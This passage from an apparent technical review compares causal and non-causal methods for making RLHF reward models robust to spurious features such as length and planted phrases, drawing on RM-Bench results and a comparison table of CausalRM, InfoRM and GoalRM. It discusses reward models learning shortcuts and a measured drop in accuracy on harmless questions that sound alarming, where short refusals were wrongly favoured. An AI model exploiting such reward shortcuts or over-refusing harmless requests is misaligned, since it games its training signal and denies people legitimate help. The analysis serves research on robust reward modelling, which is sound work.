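A causal analysis could have anticipated the main side effect. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On the easy pairs of this type, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. A proper answer to such a question is much longer than a refusal, so length is correlated with real helpfulness here. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal, and restoring those pairs to normal weight reversed about two thirds of it. They made this diagnosis without a causal graph, and few causal methods can identify the individual pairs responsible for a fault.

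It is debatable how far the method is free of causal assumptions. To build RM-Bench, its makers had a language model rewrite each response in several styles, intending to keep its correctness the same. Those rewrites are interventions, and they are based on the judgement that style should not matter. Patterning builds that judgement into the training data. RM-Bench also supplied most of the test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so a benchmark they had not used in developing the method would measure the gain better.

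### Limits of the causal view

A causal graph does not show which shortcut a network will learn first. Researchers try to predict this by studying simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on features that are easy to compute. The scratching robot's reward model received all the information it needed to recognise a scratch, but it had to combine several measurements to do so, and it failed even with more data and a larger network. When Tien and colleagues added a single input that indicated whether a scratch had happened, performance rose sharply. The new input could be computed from the old ones, so it added no new cause to the graph and only made the right feature easier to learn. For a developer wondering whether a reward model will pick up length, jargon or spacing, a theory of which features networks learn easily would be more useful than a list of common causes.

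A causal analysis also needs a graph, which preference data alone cannot fully identify. Lamparth and colleagues therefore use a statistical definition instead. They call an attribute spurious if, in the audit set, the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other attributes are known. Applying this definition requires the true reward, which nobody has for essays or advice. Frauen and colleagues advocate causal methods, but they warn that adding them to a training objective should not be expected to produce genuine causal reasoning unless the assumptions behind identification hold.

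Some "causal" methods are familiar regularisers with a causal graph added. CausalRM relies on information limits and gradient reversal, which both predate it, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes it as an extension of InfoRM. The paper also provides one of the few direct comparisons with methods that make no causal claim, in this case InfoRM and GoalRM. GoalRM trains the reward model's representation to tell preferred responses from rejected ones.

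| | Standard | InfoRM | GoalRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's accuracy, familiar mathematics datasets | 67.8% | 48.0% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Policy's accuracy, new mathematics datasets | 83.1% | 49.9% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Ranking accuracy lost to a planted phrase, familiar dialogue datasets | 11.4 points | 4.0 points | 8.9 points | 1.7 points |

CausalRM comes first in every row. But GoalRM achieves about three quarters of CausalRM's improvement over the standard model on familiar mathematics, and InfoRM achieves about three quarters of CausalRM's protection against the planted phrase. InfoRM's collapse in mathematics shows how badly compression can fail, and CausalRM avoided such a collapse. It is unclear whether the causal account explains CausalRM's remaining advantage, given the gap between its theorem and its training procedure.

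RRM and Crome have also beaten ordinary reward models, as earlier sections described, but an ordinary model is a weak baseline for testing a claim about causality. No one has yet compared patterning with a causal method on equal terms. Wang, Donoway and Murfet compare it with SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model. SteerRM gained up to 13.2 points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, and patterning gained 14.2, but the two results come from different base models, and neither method starts from a causal graph.
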